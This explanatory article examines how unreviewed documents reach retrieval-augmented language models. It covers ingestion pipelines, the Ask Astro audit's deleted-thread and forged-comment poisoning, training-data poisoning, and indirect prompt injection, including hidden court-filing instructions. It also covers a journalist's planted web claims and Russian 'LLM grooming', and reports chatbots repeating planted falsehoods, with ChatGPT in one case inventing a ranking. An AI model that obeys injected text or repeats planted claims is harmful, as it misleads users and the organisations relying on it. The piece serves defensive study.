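# Trust assumptions in LLM ingestion pipelines: how documents nobody reviewed come to shape a model's answers

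## How documents reach a language model without anyone reading them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. It learns from a fixed body of training text, so it may give a plausible but wrong answer when asked about last week's price list or a company's internal files. In *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trace the usual remedy, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), to researchers at Facebook (now Meta), who introduced it in 2020. A RAG system first fetches stored text relevant to the question and places it in the model's prompt, the text the model works from when it answers.

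The stored text usually comes from an ingestion pipeline, software that collects documents, extracts their text, splits it into pieces, converts the pieces into numbers and stores them for retrieval. A pipeline can process far more files than any staff could read, which is much of the reason for having one. Putting text where the pipeline will collect it can be enough for an attack. As Xu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), an attacker need not touch the model or the prompt that the user sees.

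### From a shared folder to the prompt

In a hypothetical case, a pump supplier emails a PDF with specifications, maintenance advice and warranty terms. Someone in purchasing glances at the first page and saves the file to a shared folder that an AI assistant uses to answer staff questions.

The shared folder is a source, a place the pipeline collects documents from. A mailbox, forum or website could also be one. A connector, software with standing permission to read a source and pass its contents on, finds the new file. One such connector is the preview version of Microsoft's indexer for SharePoint, its document-sharing service. According to Microsoft's setup guide, an administrator approves the indexer's permission to read, which in the recommended setup covers every site and file in the organisation's account. The administrator also chooses which document libraries to index and can include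 or exclude files by extension. The indexer then runs on a schedule "without any user interaction".

Other products have similar entry conditions. AWS's *Prerequisites for your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base data* requires files for Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications, to be in a supported format, such as PDF, and no larger than 50 MB. The connector described in Salesforce's *Microsoft SharePoint Unstructured (Documents) Limitations and Troubleshooting* filters files by format, size and the age of their content, then skips and logs those that fail. These checks keep out files the pipeline can't process, such as videos. They don't test whether the content is accurate, so a PDF with a false warranty term can pass all of them.

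The software tracks duplicates only in a narrow sense. Microsoft's indexer gives each file a key that combines the identifiers of its site, its library and the item itself, so it can recognise a file it has already processed and pick up only new and changed ones. A second copy in another folder has its own key, and if someone renames a folder, the indexer treats the contents as new.

Microsoft's guide lists the general fields that the indexer records for each document: name, path, size, type, time of last change and several identifiers. None of them is for an author or a reviewer. An organisation that keeps a "reviewed by" column in its library can add it to the index. Microsoft explains elsewhere that the indexer can also extract properties specific to each file format. For some formats those may include an author's name, but whoever made the file could have entered any name.

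Some products guard against unexpected changes. In one AWS product, an administrator can set a maximum deletion percentage, and if a sync would remove more than that share of documents from the index, AWS skips the deletions. This protects against a network fault or a changed permission that might make good documents disappear for a day. But removing a large batch of suspect files from the source would also exceed the limit, and their text would stay in the index until someone noticed.

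Next a parser turns the PDF into plain text. It usually can't read a file that a user has encrypted. The conversion loses most of the letterhead, typefaces and page layout that a human reader uses to judge where a document came from. The extracted text can also differ from what a person sees in the file, a mismatch called extraction divergence.

The pipeline then cuts the text into chunks, pieces that it stores and retrieves as single units. AWS's *Set up a data source for your knowledge base* gives Bedrock's default chunk size as at most about 300 tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, and 300 of them make a little over 200 English words, so a 4,000-word PDF becomes roughly eighteen chunks. Mu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which large chunks bury the central point and small ones break up the sense. The software cuts by length, regardless of which sentences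 depend on each other. Suppose page one of the PDF limits the warranty to pumps for indoor use, and the warranty terms are on page seven. The two passages end up in different chunks, so a question about the warranty may retrieve the terms without the limit, and the answer can mislead even though the document is honest.

An embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that software can use to compute how close the chunk is in meaning to other text. The pipeline completes ingestion by storing the embedding and the text together in an index. A chunk describing a two-year warranty and a chunk describing a ten-year warranty cover the same subject in nearly the same words, so their embeddings will usually be close together, and neither embedding shows which description is true.

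Weeks later an employee asks how long the warranty runs. The system embeds the question too, and the retriever compares it with the stored chunks. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers treated as arrows. For a question *q* and a chunk *d*:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths, and dividing by it makes the score depend only on direction. The score is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Top-k retrieval returns the *k* stored chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

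Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. In this example, the question is (1, 0) and the system returns the top two chunks. All the arrows below have length 1, so dividing by their lengths changes nothing. Chunk A, at (0.8, 0.6), scores 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8.

| Chunk | Embedding | Score | In the top two before C arrives | In the top two afterwards |
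|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | yes | no |
| C | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | not yet stored | yes |

B is still in the index, unchanged, but the model will not receive it for this question. So a person who can add text to a source can push a correct passage out of an answer without permission to change that passage. Many systems refine the ranking. Mu and colleagues describe rerankers, which score the shortlist a second time, and hybrid search, which adds keyword matching. These refinements can change which chunk ranks highest, but the ranking is still based on relevance.

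The last step joins the retrieved chunks to the question. In *RAG Security and Privacy*, Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025) write the combined input as *q′* = (*q*, *D_q*), where *q* is the question and *D_q* is the set of retrieved documents, and the answer as *y* = *G*(*q′*), where *G* is the language model. As the notation shows, *G* receives a single input. The supplier's sentences are therefore in the same prompt as the employee's question and, in most applications, the company's own instructions to the assistant.

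### Who runs the pipeline and who writes to its sources

A practitioner's blog post, tianpan.co's *Your RAG Corpus Trust Boundary Is Whoever Can Write to Its Sources*, separates two trust boundaries. The pipeline boundary depends on who can change the ingestion code, the embedding model or the index, while the content boundary depends on who can write to the underlying sources. The post uses this distinction to rebut a claim the engineers behind the assistant might make, that they control its data because they wrote the code and run the database.

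Suppose the company secures the pipeline boundary carefully. Two engineers must approve every code change, the index has its own credentials, and an intruder would struggle to alter a stored chunk directly. The supplier has no account on any of these systems, but its PDF still arrives with the next scheduled run because the pipeline is designed to collect files from that folder.

The usual document permissions don't close the gap either, because they only limit who may read a document. Microsoft's indexer has preview support for access control lists, and the company advises production systems to preserve users' permissions and apply them at query time. That stops an employee from reading the board's minutes through the assistant, but everyone in purchasing is allowed to read the supplier's problem PDF.

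The size of the group inside the content boundary depends on the source. For an internal wiki it is the employees, for a support queue it is every customer who can open a ticket, and for a public review site it is almost anyone. tianpan.co recommends planning for the worst writer in each group rather than the average one, which seems right for deliberate attacks, though it takes a lot of resources. The group can also include people who aren't on a folder's permission list. In the pump example, only purchasing staff can save files to the folder, but they save what suppliers send them, so the suppliers are in effect writers of that source too.

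Formal work on RAG security has been slow to focus on who can write to a source. Arzanipour and colleagues classify attackers by how much access they have to the model and how much they know about its training data and documents. These two scales distinguish insiders from outsiders well enough, but neither covers the ability to write to a source. Yet the researchers define poisoning as placing text in a source so that the system later gives an answer the attacker wants. This depends entirely on being able to write to the source and requires no change to the retriever or the model.

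Research on defences shows a similar gap. Xu and colleagues classified 135 works on RAG security by the point in the pipeline where each attack or defence first acts. Of the 64 attack papers, 42 cover attacks that first act before retrieval, on the content of the documents. Only four of the 56 defence papers cover defences that first act there. A language model did much of the screening, and experts then cut 552 eligible works to 132 before adding three more. They warn against reading their figures as exact measurements of the field, and the figures count papers rather than actual attacks. Even so, the gap between 42 and four is wide enough that it would remain if many of the papers were misclassified.

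### Four conditions for influence

Someone with write access can influence an answer only if four things happen. The pipeline's rules must admit the document to the index, which makes it an eligible document. The parser must extract the relevant text, and the retriever must return that text for some question. Finally, the model must adopt the text, meaning that its answer or action follows the text despite competing passages and what the model learned in training.

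Mu and colleagues use a shorter list of two conditions, retrieval and generation, which correspond to the last two steps. Arzanipour and colleagues count a poisoning attack as successful as soon as the retriever returns a planted document for the target question. That definition is reasonable for studying retrievers, but it doesn't measure whether the answer changes. Comparing success rates across papers therefore requires checking whether each rate measures retrieval or changed answers.

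The conditions also apply at different times. The pipeline settles eligibility and extraction when it processes a file. AWS's *Sync a data source* describes updates as incremental, so a later run processes only documents that have been added, modified or deleted. A PDF that passed the checks in March will not be checked again in June unless it changes. Retrieval and adoption are determined anew for each question.

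An invented calculation shows why this matters. Assume the PDF is eligible. Let extraction of the planted text succeed with chance 0.9, and let the chance that a question both retrieves the text and leads the model to adopt it be 0.15. For a single question the chance of an effect is 0.9 × 0.15, or 13.5%, which might look tolerable. Over *n* independent questions the chance of at least one effect is

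0.9 × (1 − 0.85^*n*)

With 20 questions that comes to about 87%. Five questions are enough to pass one half.

The factor of 0.9 stays outside the bracket because extraction happens only once. If it fails, no number of questions will help the attacker, so the total can never exceed 90%. Treating every step as a fresh chance at each question would give about 94%, which is too high. This structure helps a defender, because a check at ingestion that halved the 0.9 would halve the risk for every later question, whereas halving the 0.15 would leave a risk that still grows toward 90% with use.

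Real questions are not independent. Staff ask about the same few topics, and a chunk that ranks first for one wording of a question will probably rank first for the next. At a given average rate, this clustering lowers the chance of at least one effect, but when the text does get through, it may reach everyone who asks about warranties. The 0.15 is also a made-up number, and an attacker who can guess the likely questions will raise it by writing text to match them.

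### False content and injected instructions

One way planted text can work is by making a false claim, such as a ten-year warranty on a pump whose warranty lasts two years. The assistant repeats the claim, perhaps with a link to the PDF. The model has answered from the documents, as its designers intended, and the fault lies in the document. An honest supplier's outdated data sheet produces the same result without any attacker.

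The text can also address the model directly, telling it to recommend this supplier whenever someone asks about pumps, whatever the other documents contain. Indirect prompt injection occurs when a model follows instructions in retrieved text that the user did not write. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Bing's chat service, which then ran on GPT-4. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, and noted that an attacker could reach a system that searches private files by planting text in those files. If the assistant can send email or call other software, an injected instruction may lead it to take an action, so the harm can go well beyond a wrong answer.

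Ordinary documents have carried such instructions. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes two court cases. In Brazil, lawyers put an instruction to the court's AI system into a petition, and the system flagged and blocked it. In Connecticut, a man representing himself hid text in his filings that told any AI reviewer to side with him. He lost his electronic filing privileges, and the court said it did not use AI to review filings. The cases are relevant because the instructions came from people who were entitled to file documents with the court.

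The distinction matters for defence because a filter for commands will pass a false warranty term, which contains none, and fact-checking may miss a command, which may make no factual claim.

A language model can't simply ignore commands that turn up in documents, and *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why. Databases had a related problem, where an attacker could type a database command into a web form and have the database run it. Programmers solved that with parameterised queries, which pass the user's input separately from the command, so the database engine can never interpret the input as an instruction. The same fix isn't available for language models, because a model has no separate channels for instructions and data. It has one sequence of tokens and predicts the next one.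 In the post's example, a recruiter uses a tool that scores CVs. The instruction to score and the candidate's CV arrive in the same prompt, so a sentence in the CV can pass for part of the instruction.

Chat systems wrap each part of the prompt in tags that identify it as the user's words, the model's own, or material that a tool fetched. But the tags are more tokens in the same stream, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much these tags affect a model's internal representation of who is speaking. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal state as input, on identical passages in different tags, so that only the tags could make a difference. They then found that writing style had more effect than the tags. When text in the style of a user's request was labelled as tool output, the probes in four models still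 gave it an average probability of 76 to 88% of being the user's.

Models do not always obey what they read. In the same paper, ordinary injections in a web page succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts against most of the models tested, and in 26% against gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to training on familiar attacks rather than to a reliable ability to identify who is speaking. Their main evidence is that success rose to between 56 and 70% on every model when they disguised the injected text as a more trusted part of the model's context. The models date from 2025 and the probes covered only mid-sized ones, so newer and larger models may do better.

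*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix like the one databases got. Even the low success rates are less reassuring in a pipeline than in a laboratory, because the planted chunk stays in the index. If it were retrieved for 100 questions and the model followed it 2% of the time, independently each time, the chance that the model would follow it at least once would be about 87%.

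## Scheduled collection from forums and code repositories: the Ask Astro audit

A planted chunk can stay in an index long after the page it came from has disappeared. In July 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits published *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app*, which describes how an attacker could make this happen. Ask Astro is a chatbot for technical questions about Apache Airflow, an open-source program that schedules and runs data-processing jobs. Astronomer, a company that sells services for running Airflow, built the bot and published its code.

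The audit lists four flaws. Two let an outsider put false material into the bot's answers. A third, in the database's client software, could expose private documents if a company kept them in the same database as public ones. The fourth, a prompt injection in the step that rewords questions, could do little except increase the bill.

Astronomer meant other developers to copy Ask Astro's design, which it calls a reference architecture, and suggests adapting it by replacing the sources of information. In the setup instructions, *ask-astro Apache Airflow®*, a developer includes a new repository by adding a line to a list and running the job again. The instructions do not prompt the developer to ask who can write to that repository. Trail of Bits expected many new RAG developers to start from Ask Astro and run into the same problems, partly because it combines popular tools such as the LangChain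 programming library and the Weaviate database.

It's hard to tell how many did. In 2025 Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, counted 53 forks, or copies of the code made by other GitHub users. Some forks are never used, and people can borrow a design without forking the code, so the count is weak evidence either way.

### What the bot collected

Ask Astro's sources ranged from pages that only a company could edit to forums open to anyone with an account.

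| Source | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Official documentation for Airflow, three Astronomer tools and the OpenLineage project | Maintainers, and contributors whose changes they accept |
| Astronomer's blog | The company |
| Code in the Astronomer Registry, a library of workflow components | Users who submit components |
| GitHub issues for Airflow, where people report and discuss bugs | Anyone with a GitHub account |
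| Stack Overflow threads with the "airflow" tag | Anyone with a Stack Overflow account |

Astronomer's instructions add a troubleshooting channel on Slack, a chat service. The pipeline's only content filter skipped Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or lower, so an answer needed just one more upvote than downvotes to get through. Otherwise, Ask Astro treated a stranger's comment on GitHub the same as the official manual.

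The later steps didn't restore the distinction. When a user asks a question, a language model rewords it in two ways, and the database returns the closest documents. A reranker then reorders them, and another model call drops any that look irrelevant. All of these steps select for relevance, and a document that answers the user's exact question is highly relevant even if the answer is false.

The database also held little that could have helped. Astronomer's *Ask Astro*, a blog post on the design, lists four fields for each stored document: its source, a link, the text and a hash (a short fingerprint of the content). There is no field for an author or a score. Astronomer started with more specific fields for each kind of document, but simplified them so that developers could add sources quickly, accepting less refined search results in exchange.

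### A thread that exists only while the pipeline is collecting

Trail of Bits gave its highest rating in the audit, High, to a flaw in how Ask Astro handled deleted material. To exploit it, an attacker needs a few fake accounts (sock puppets) and some idea of when the pipeline collects data. The times below are invented, but the order of events follows the audit's scenario.

| Time | On the forum | In the index |
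|---|---|---|
| Sunday, 01:50 | Sock puppets post a question, a false answer and some grateful replies | Nothing yet |
| Sunday, 02:00 | The thread is still up | The pipeline copies and stores the thread |
| Sunday, 02:30 | The attacker deletes the thread | The copy remains |
| Monday, 09:00 | Moderators have nothing to find | The bot can retrieve the false answer |
| Next run | There is no thread to collect | The copy still remains |

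Astronomer's instructions describe scheduled runs that add new documents, update changed ones and skip unchanged ones. Each run reads only what the source contains at that time, so to detect a deleted thread, the software would have to compare its list of stored documents with the source's current list. Trail of Bits found no such check, and no way to remove a document known to be wrong.

Rebuilding the database wouldn't necessarily help either. According to Astronomer's instructions, the job that loads everything at once saves the collected text to files on its first run, and later runs load from those files to save time. Each rebuild would therefore reload any thread collected in that first run until someone replaced the files.

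The schedule was public. The instructions describe the runs as nightly, and Ecosyste.ms' *Issues* lists a public request to change the interval from daily to weekly, along with a code change to do it. If an attacker posts a thread at a random time and it stays up for one hour, and collection takes only a moment, the chance of the thread being collected is 1 in 24 (about 4%) with daily runs and 1 in 168 (about 0.6%) with weekly runs. Weekly runs therefore make it less likely that a randomly timed thread is collected, but an attacker who knows the start time can make collection almost certain under either schedule.

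The missing check causes problems even without an attacker. A user may post a mistaken fix and delete it the next morning, or accidentally paste a password, and the bot keeps the text.

Trail of Bits attributes the flaw mainly to Ask Astro being a reference implementation, which wouldn't have the moderation that most organisations need in production. That is fair to Astronomer, but anyone who copied the design without knowing what to add could have the same flaw. The audit shows that a planted thread would become eligible and its text would reach the index. It doesn't measure how often the bot would retrieve the thread or repeat its claim, and it reports no case of anyone carrying out the attack.

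### Comments that pass for someone else's thread

GitHub issues were the other route to false answers. Ask Astro downloaded each issue with its comments and pasted them into a text template that listed the title, date, author and status above the discussion. It then used text patterns to remove boilerplate, such as the standard wording of a form that contributors fill in.

Several of these patterns were greedy, meaning they matched as much text as possible. For example, a greedy rule for removing bracketed text would reduce "Restart the server (see notes) and wait ten minutes (or longer)" to "Restart the server", because it deletes everything from the first opening bracket to the last closing one. A lazy rule stops at the nearest closing bracket each time, so it would keep "and wait ten minutes".

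In an issue thread, a greedy rule could delete genuine comments that sat between two pieces of boilerplate. A commenter could cause this deliberately by repeating the boilerplate's closing words below a discussion that already contained it. Readers on GitHub would still see the whole discussion, but the bot's copy would lack the deleted comments, including any correction from a maintainer.

The template could also let an attacker disguise who wrote a comment. Ask Astro stored each issue as one string of text, and when a user asked a question, it joined the retrieved documents into a longer string with no reliable boundary between them. A comment laid out like the template could therefore look like the start of a different issue, with an author line the attacker chose. That line could name an Astronomer engineer, even though GitHub shows the comment under the attacker's own account.

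This defeats the common advice to give more weight to statements from the vendor's own staff. An author name stored as text is no evidence of authorship, because anyone who can write the surrounding text can also write the name. Ask Astro started with better evidence, because GitHub's interface supplies the account name separately from the comment. But the pipeline pasted both into the same string, so no later step could reliably tell them apart.

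More recent products treat authorship differently. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that limits which items an AI agent may see, based on the author's relationship to the repository and the vetting each item has had. Imitating a maintainer's style in a comment shouldn't change either. GitBook, a documentation service that also indexes GitHub issues, skips unresolved issues and spam and stores no user information. An assistant built on GitBook's index therefore can't wrongly trust a stored author name, but it also can't use authorship to prefer a maintainer's answer.

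Trail of Bits rated the GitHub flaw Low, perhaps because the forged comment stays in public view, where a moderator might catch it. It reports that the project fixed the flaw in code change 325. The change's description on GitHub mentions only making the clean-up patterns lazy. That alone wouldn't stop comments that imitate the template, so forged threads may have remained possible. Trail of Bits reports no fix for the flaw with deleted threads.

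### The earlier attacks on training data

Trail of Bits took its names for both attacks from research on the huge web collections that developers use to train models. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how an attacker could get material into such a collection. Most earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker could do this.

Split-view poisoning exploits the gap between what a dataset's maintainer saw and what someone else downloads later. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user fetches the images. If a domain on the list has expired, anyone can buy it and serve different images. Carlini and colleagues calculated that about $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. They bought a few domains from each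 of ten datasets, returned error messages instead of images, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier attacks and found none.

Front-running poisoning suits an attacker who can change a page only briefly. The attacker makes the change just before a scheduled copy, so that moderators correct the live page too late. If the copy happens at time *t* and moderators need time Δ to catch a bad edit, then an edit made at time *e* ends up in the copy when

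*t* − Δ ≤ *e* ≤ *t*

Carlini and colleagues used Wikipedia as the test case because it publishes regular snapshots and works through the articles in a predictable order. In most cases, they could predict when a snapshot would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes. From this and records of how quickly editors undo bad changes, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot. They made no edits, and they expected account bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier targets than the English one.

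The deleted-thread attack on Ask Astro is clearly front-running, except that the attacker removes the evidence instead of waiting for a moderator to do it. The "split-view" label fits the GitHub flaw more loosely. Carlini and colleagues describe two views separated in time, whereas a forged comment produces two views at once, one on GitHub and one in the prompt.

### What changes when the target is a search index

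An attacker needs much less material to affect an index than a training set. In a simulated attack on a model trained on LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 of the 400 million images and changed how the model classified a chosen picture in 60% of cases. In an index, one passage may be enough if it ranks near the top for the right question. Trail of Bits also points out that many RAG collections are far smaller than training sets and so easier to poison.

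The attacker also gets results sooner. Poisoned training data has no effect until someone trains a model on it and deploys it, while a planted thread can affect answers after the next collection. If the chatbot is public, the attacker can then ask the target question, see whether the false answer appears, and reword the thread before the following collection.

The defender's main advantage is that an index is easier to correct than a trained model. An operator who finds the bad chunk can delete it, but material absorbed in training is not stored in any single place where it could be deleted.

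The remedy for split-view poisoning doesn't carry over well to search indexes. Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers publish a hash of each original file so that downloaders can discard anything that no longer matches, and six of the datasets adopted this. The test is strict even for training data. Of 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 collection, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A search index is supposed to keep up with changes, so it typically treats a changed hash as a reason to take in the new version, not discard it. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building RAG systems, does this in its updating mode.

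Delaying ingestion carries over better to a support bot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that holding Wikipedia edits for a day instead of five minutes before completing a snapshot would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. The bot could hold a new thread for a day and check that it still exists before indexing it. A thread deleted after 40 minutes would fail that check, and an attacker who left it up would give moderators a day to find it. Users would wait a day longer for new fixes, which seems acceptable for most support questions. Patient attackers could still post on a forum that few moderators watch.

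### Making deletions reach the index

Trail of Bits recommended an automated process to promptly remove untrusted pages from the database when a moderator deletes them at the source. Other changes at a source should also reach the database. For the deleted thread, this would limit the damage to the time between collection and the next check. With weekly checks, the false answer could still be live for a week.

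The auditors also warned against relying on synchronisation alone, because forum moderators may not share the bot operator's goals. A moderator might remove spam within minutes but leave up an outdated workaround because it breaks no forum rule. The auditors therefore wanted people to keep reviewing the database itself, which takes staff time, and to record their actions in each document's provenance. They also advised testing every text-processing step with real data, edge cases and simulated attacks. A test with two pieces of boilerplate in one thread would probably have exposed the greedy patterns.

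Documentation from 2024 to 2026 suggests that popular tools can remove documents from a database when they are deleted at the source, but often don't unless a developer enables this. In 2025, the reference page for LangChain's *index* function, which loads documents into a database, listed None as the default for the "cleanup" setting. LangChain's source code defines None as "Do not delete any documents." LangChain identifies documents by their hashes, so an edited page enters as a new document and, under the default, the old version stays in the database. Correcting a false page at the source would then leave the false text available for retrieval.

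Similarly, LlamaIndex's 2024 reference gives "upserts" as the default mode, which adds and updates documents. A separate mode also deletes documents that have gone missing. An example in the August 2026 documentation prints a message that the strategy is "upserts", which suggests that the default hasn't changed.

Even a setting with "cleanup" in its name may not remove documents that were deleted from the source. Flowise, another tool for building such applications, illustrates incremental cleanup with two documents, "Cat" and "Dog". If the user deletes "Dog" and changes "Cat" to "Cats", the database contains "Cats" and "Dog" after the next run. According to Glean's *Indexing modes*, a full crawl in its company search product removes documents that have disappeared from the source, while an incremental crawl, which uses fewer resources, leaves them in place.

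This caution is reasonable because good documents can look deleted after an interrupted run, which is also why AWS limits bulk deletions. LangChain warns that its full cleanup mode will remove documents it shouldn't unless it gets the entire dataset each time, and Glean says a full crawl is never safe to run partially. An ordinary company probably sees failed downloads more often than poisoned threads, so a default that keeps everything is understandable. That default seems harder to justify for a public forum, where strangers can post and delete as they please.

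Some systems make deletion difficult whatever the settings. *VikingRAG* (2026) compares several RAG designs but reports no deletion time for BookRAG, because BookRAG doesn't naturally support removing a single document from a larger collection. Removing the stored chunk may also leave copies of its content elsewhere. *Lightfoot* (2026), a system designed for complete deletion, also clears facts that a model extracted from the document, vectors held in memory, log entries that cite the document and topic summaries that covered it. A system that doesn't clear the summaries could delete the false thread and still repeat its claim from one of them.

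A deleted document can also leave a trace in the search structure. Many vector databases link each embedding to some of its near neighbours and search by following those links. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) points out that deleting a document removes its identifier but doesn't rebuild the links as if the document had never been added, so later searches may return different neighbours than they otherwise would. This is a smaller worry than a leftover summary, because the planted text no longer reaches the model. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems with lasting memory, notes that standard retrieval benchmarks use collections that never change, so they don't test what happens after a deletion.

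## Open web pages as a source: planted articles in AI search answers

Ask Astro's developers at least chose which sites their bot would collect from. An assistant with web search, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, can use almost any public page, and nobody has to review the page first. Anyone who can put up a website can therefore write something the assistant may quote.

### How a page becomes eligible

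A search engine collects most pages before anyone asks a question. It uses a crawler, a program that downloads pages and follows their links to find more. The search engine then extracts each page's text and adds it to an index. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away, or submit a new page's address to have it crawled sooner.

A page published last week can affect an assistant's answer only if the assistant runs a search instead of answering from its training alone. To search, the assistant writes one or more queries, and the search engine ranks the pages in its index by how well they match and by signs of reputation, such as links from other sites. The assistant then puts selected passages from some of the top results into the model's prompt. The live page may have changed since the crawler visited it, and split-view poisoning exploits that gap.

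Search engines' spam rules demote or remove pages that copy other sites in bulk, buy links or hide text from readers (hidden text causes separate problems at the parsing step). These rules deal with cheating to gain rank, so an original article on its author's own website can comply with all of them and still be false.

AI companies disclose little about how their assistants handle these steps. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Claude searches with Brave and Gemini with Google's own index, while OpenAI has used a mix of Bing and Google and has been less open about its search sources. Two assistants can therefore answer the same question from different sets of eligible pages.

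### A hot dog contest that never happened

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, tested how easy it is to plant a claim in AI answers. He describes the experiment in Scientific American's podcast interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. A search specialist had told him that people were changing AI tools' answers by publishing articles on their own sites. So he wrote "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his personal website, which gets little traffic, and ranked himself first. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, he wrote that he had eaten 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota contest that doesn't exist.

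Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) were repeating the claim, Gemini almost word for word. Claude didn't repeat it, and Gizmodo couldn't tell whether Claude was better at rejecting such claims or just slower to pick them up. Claude's different search index is another possible reason.

Germain also published an article about invented traffic police officers who excel at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for the subject during the recording, the AI Overview named two of the officers and credited one with reducing accidents.

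Germain reported that Google and OpenAI said they already knew about the problem and were working on it. Gizmodo later found that Google now answered that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT made up a new ranking of four well-known journalists. When Gizmodo pressed it for real data, its reply attributed Germain's title to a single misleading or humorous source. These changes don't show that either company had fixed the underlying weakness, because Germain and others had by then written about the hoax, and a search would turn up pages that contradicted the claim.

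Germain's experiment shows that one person's page can become eligible, reach the prompt and shape the answer within a day. It doesn't give a success rate. He used two joke subjects, and neither account includes the number of times he put each question to each assistant.

Companies have better reasons to try this than Germain did. Gizmodo relays his examples, including a brand of cannabis gummies that got AI tools to call its products free of side effects. AI answers about gold investment accounts and Turkish hair transplant clinics came from press releases promoting the firms those answers recommended. A list of search results would show the user who was making the claim. An AI answer may include a link, but Germain says people rarely click on it.

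### Why subjects with few pages are easy to influence

Gizmodo notes that Google's data shows almost no searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so Germain had almost no competition. Researchers call a subject with little reliable coverage a data void, a term from work on search engines.

Ranking is relative, so the effort an attacker needs depends on what else exists. Suppose an assistant reads the top *k* pages for a question, and *n* relevant pages are already in the index. If *n* is smaller than *k*, the assistant will read a new page wherever it ranks. Otherwise the new page must outrank at least

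*n* − *k* + 1

of the existing ones. If the assistant reads five pages and three already cover the subject, the new page doesn't have to outrank any of them. If 200 cover it, the new page must outrank 196.

A void also makes the model more likely to adopt the claim, because the model may have no other information about the subject, either in the prompt or from its training. On a well-covered subject, a planted page that reached the top five would usually appear alongside four pages that contradict it.

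An invented event starts out as a data void because nobody has written about it. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, gives the example of a Danish F-16 pilot who never existed. An attacker making a false claim about a real and popular subject, such as what Plato believed, would have to compete with a huge number of pages that agree with one another.

The advantage can disappear quickly. Business Insider reporter Katie Notopoulos published an article that gave her the hot dog title after a supposed later contest in Paris, but the assistant she tested still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because several pages now repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which said it was false. If he's right, debunking a false claim can raise its ranking while giving the model a reason to reject it.

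An assistant can face a void on a subject that news sites cover well. FDD points out that many major news sites charge for access and block AI companies' crawlers, while state media are free to read. A subscriber might find a dozen careful articles on a subject where the assistant finds only propaganda.

### The Pravda network

Germain needed only one page because he chose the question. A Russian operation known as the Pravda network instead publishes on an enormous scale, using about 150 websites to republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. It is separate from the old Communist Party newspaper and the Pravda.ru sites. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network's administration to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

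The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* cites an estimate that Russian propaganda sites publish at least 3.6 million articles a year. The estimate comes from the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation. The sites have no search function, many scroll badly, and the articles contain obvious mistranslations. One English-language site averaged only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the articles were probably meant for machines to read, and named the tactic "LLM grooming".

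The term covers poisoning both training data and search indexes. Links to Pravda pages in an answer are evidence that a search retrieved those pages, not that they affected the model's training.

### One audit found 33%, another 5%

The best-known measurement comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Its report *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes a test of ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, NewsGuard wrote one neutral prompt, one that assumed the claim was true and one designed to elicit misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about a third of their answers, debunked it in 48% and gave no useful response in the rest.

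One of the prompts was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" The Ukrainian president had not banned Donald Trump's social media app, which had never been available in Ukraine. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact, often citing Pravda articles.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*) found a much lower rate. In April 2025, the researchers put 13 yes-or-no questions to four chatbots, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern.

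| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Subjects | 15 false claims spread by the network | 5 questions from NewsGuard's audit, 5 on obscure Pravda stories, 3 on widely debunked claims |
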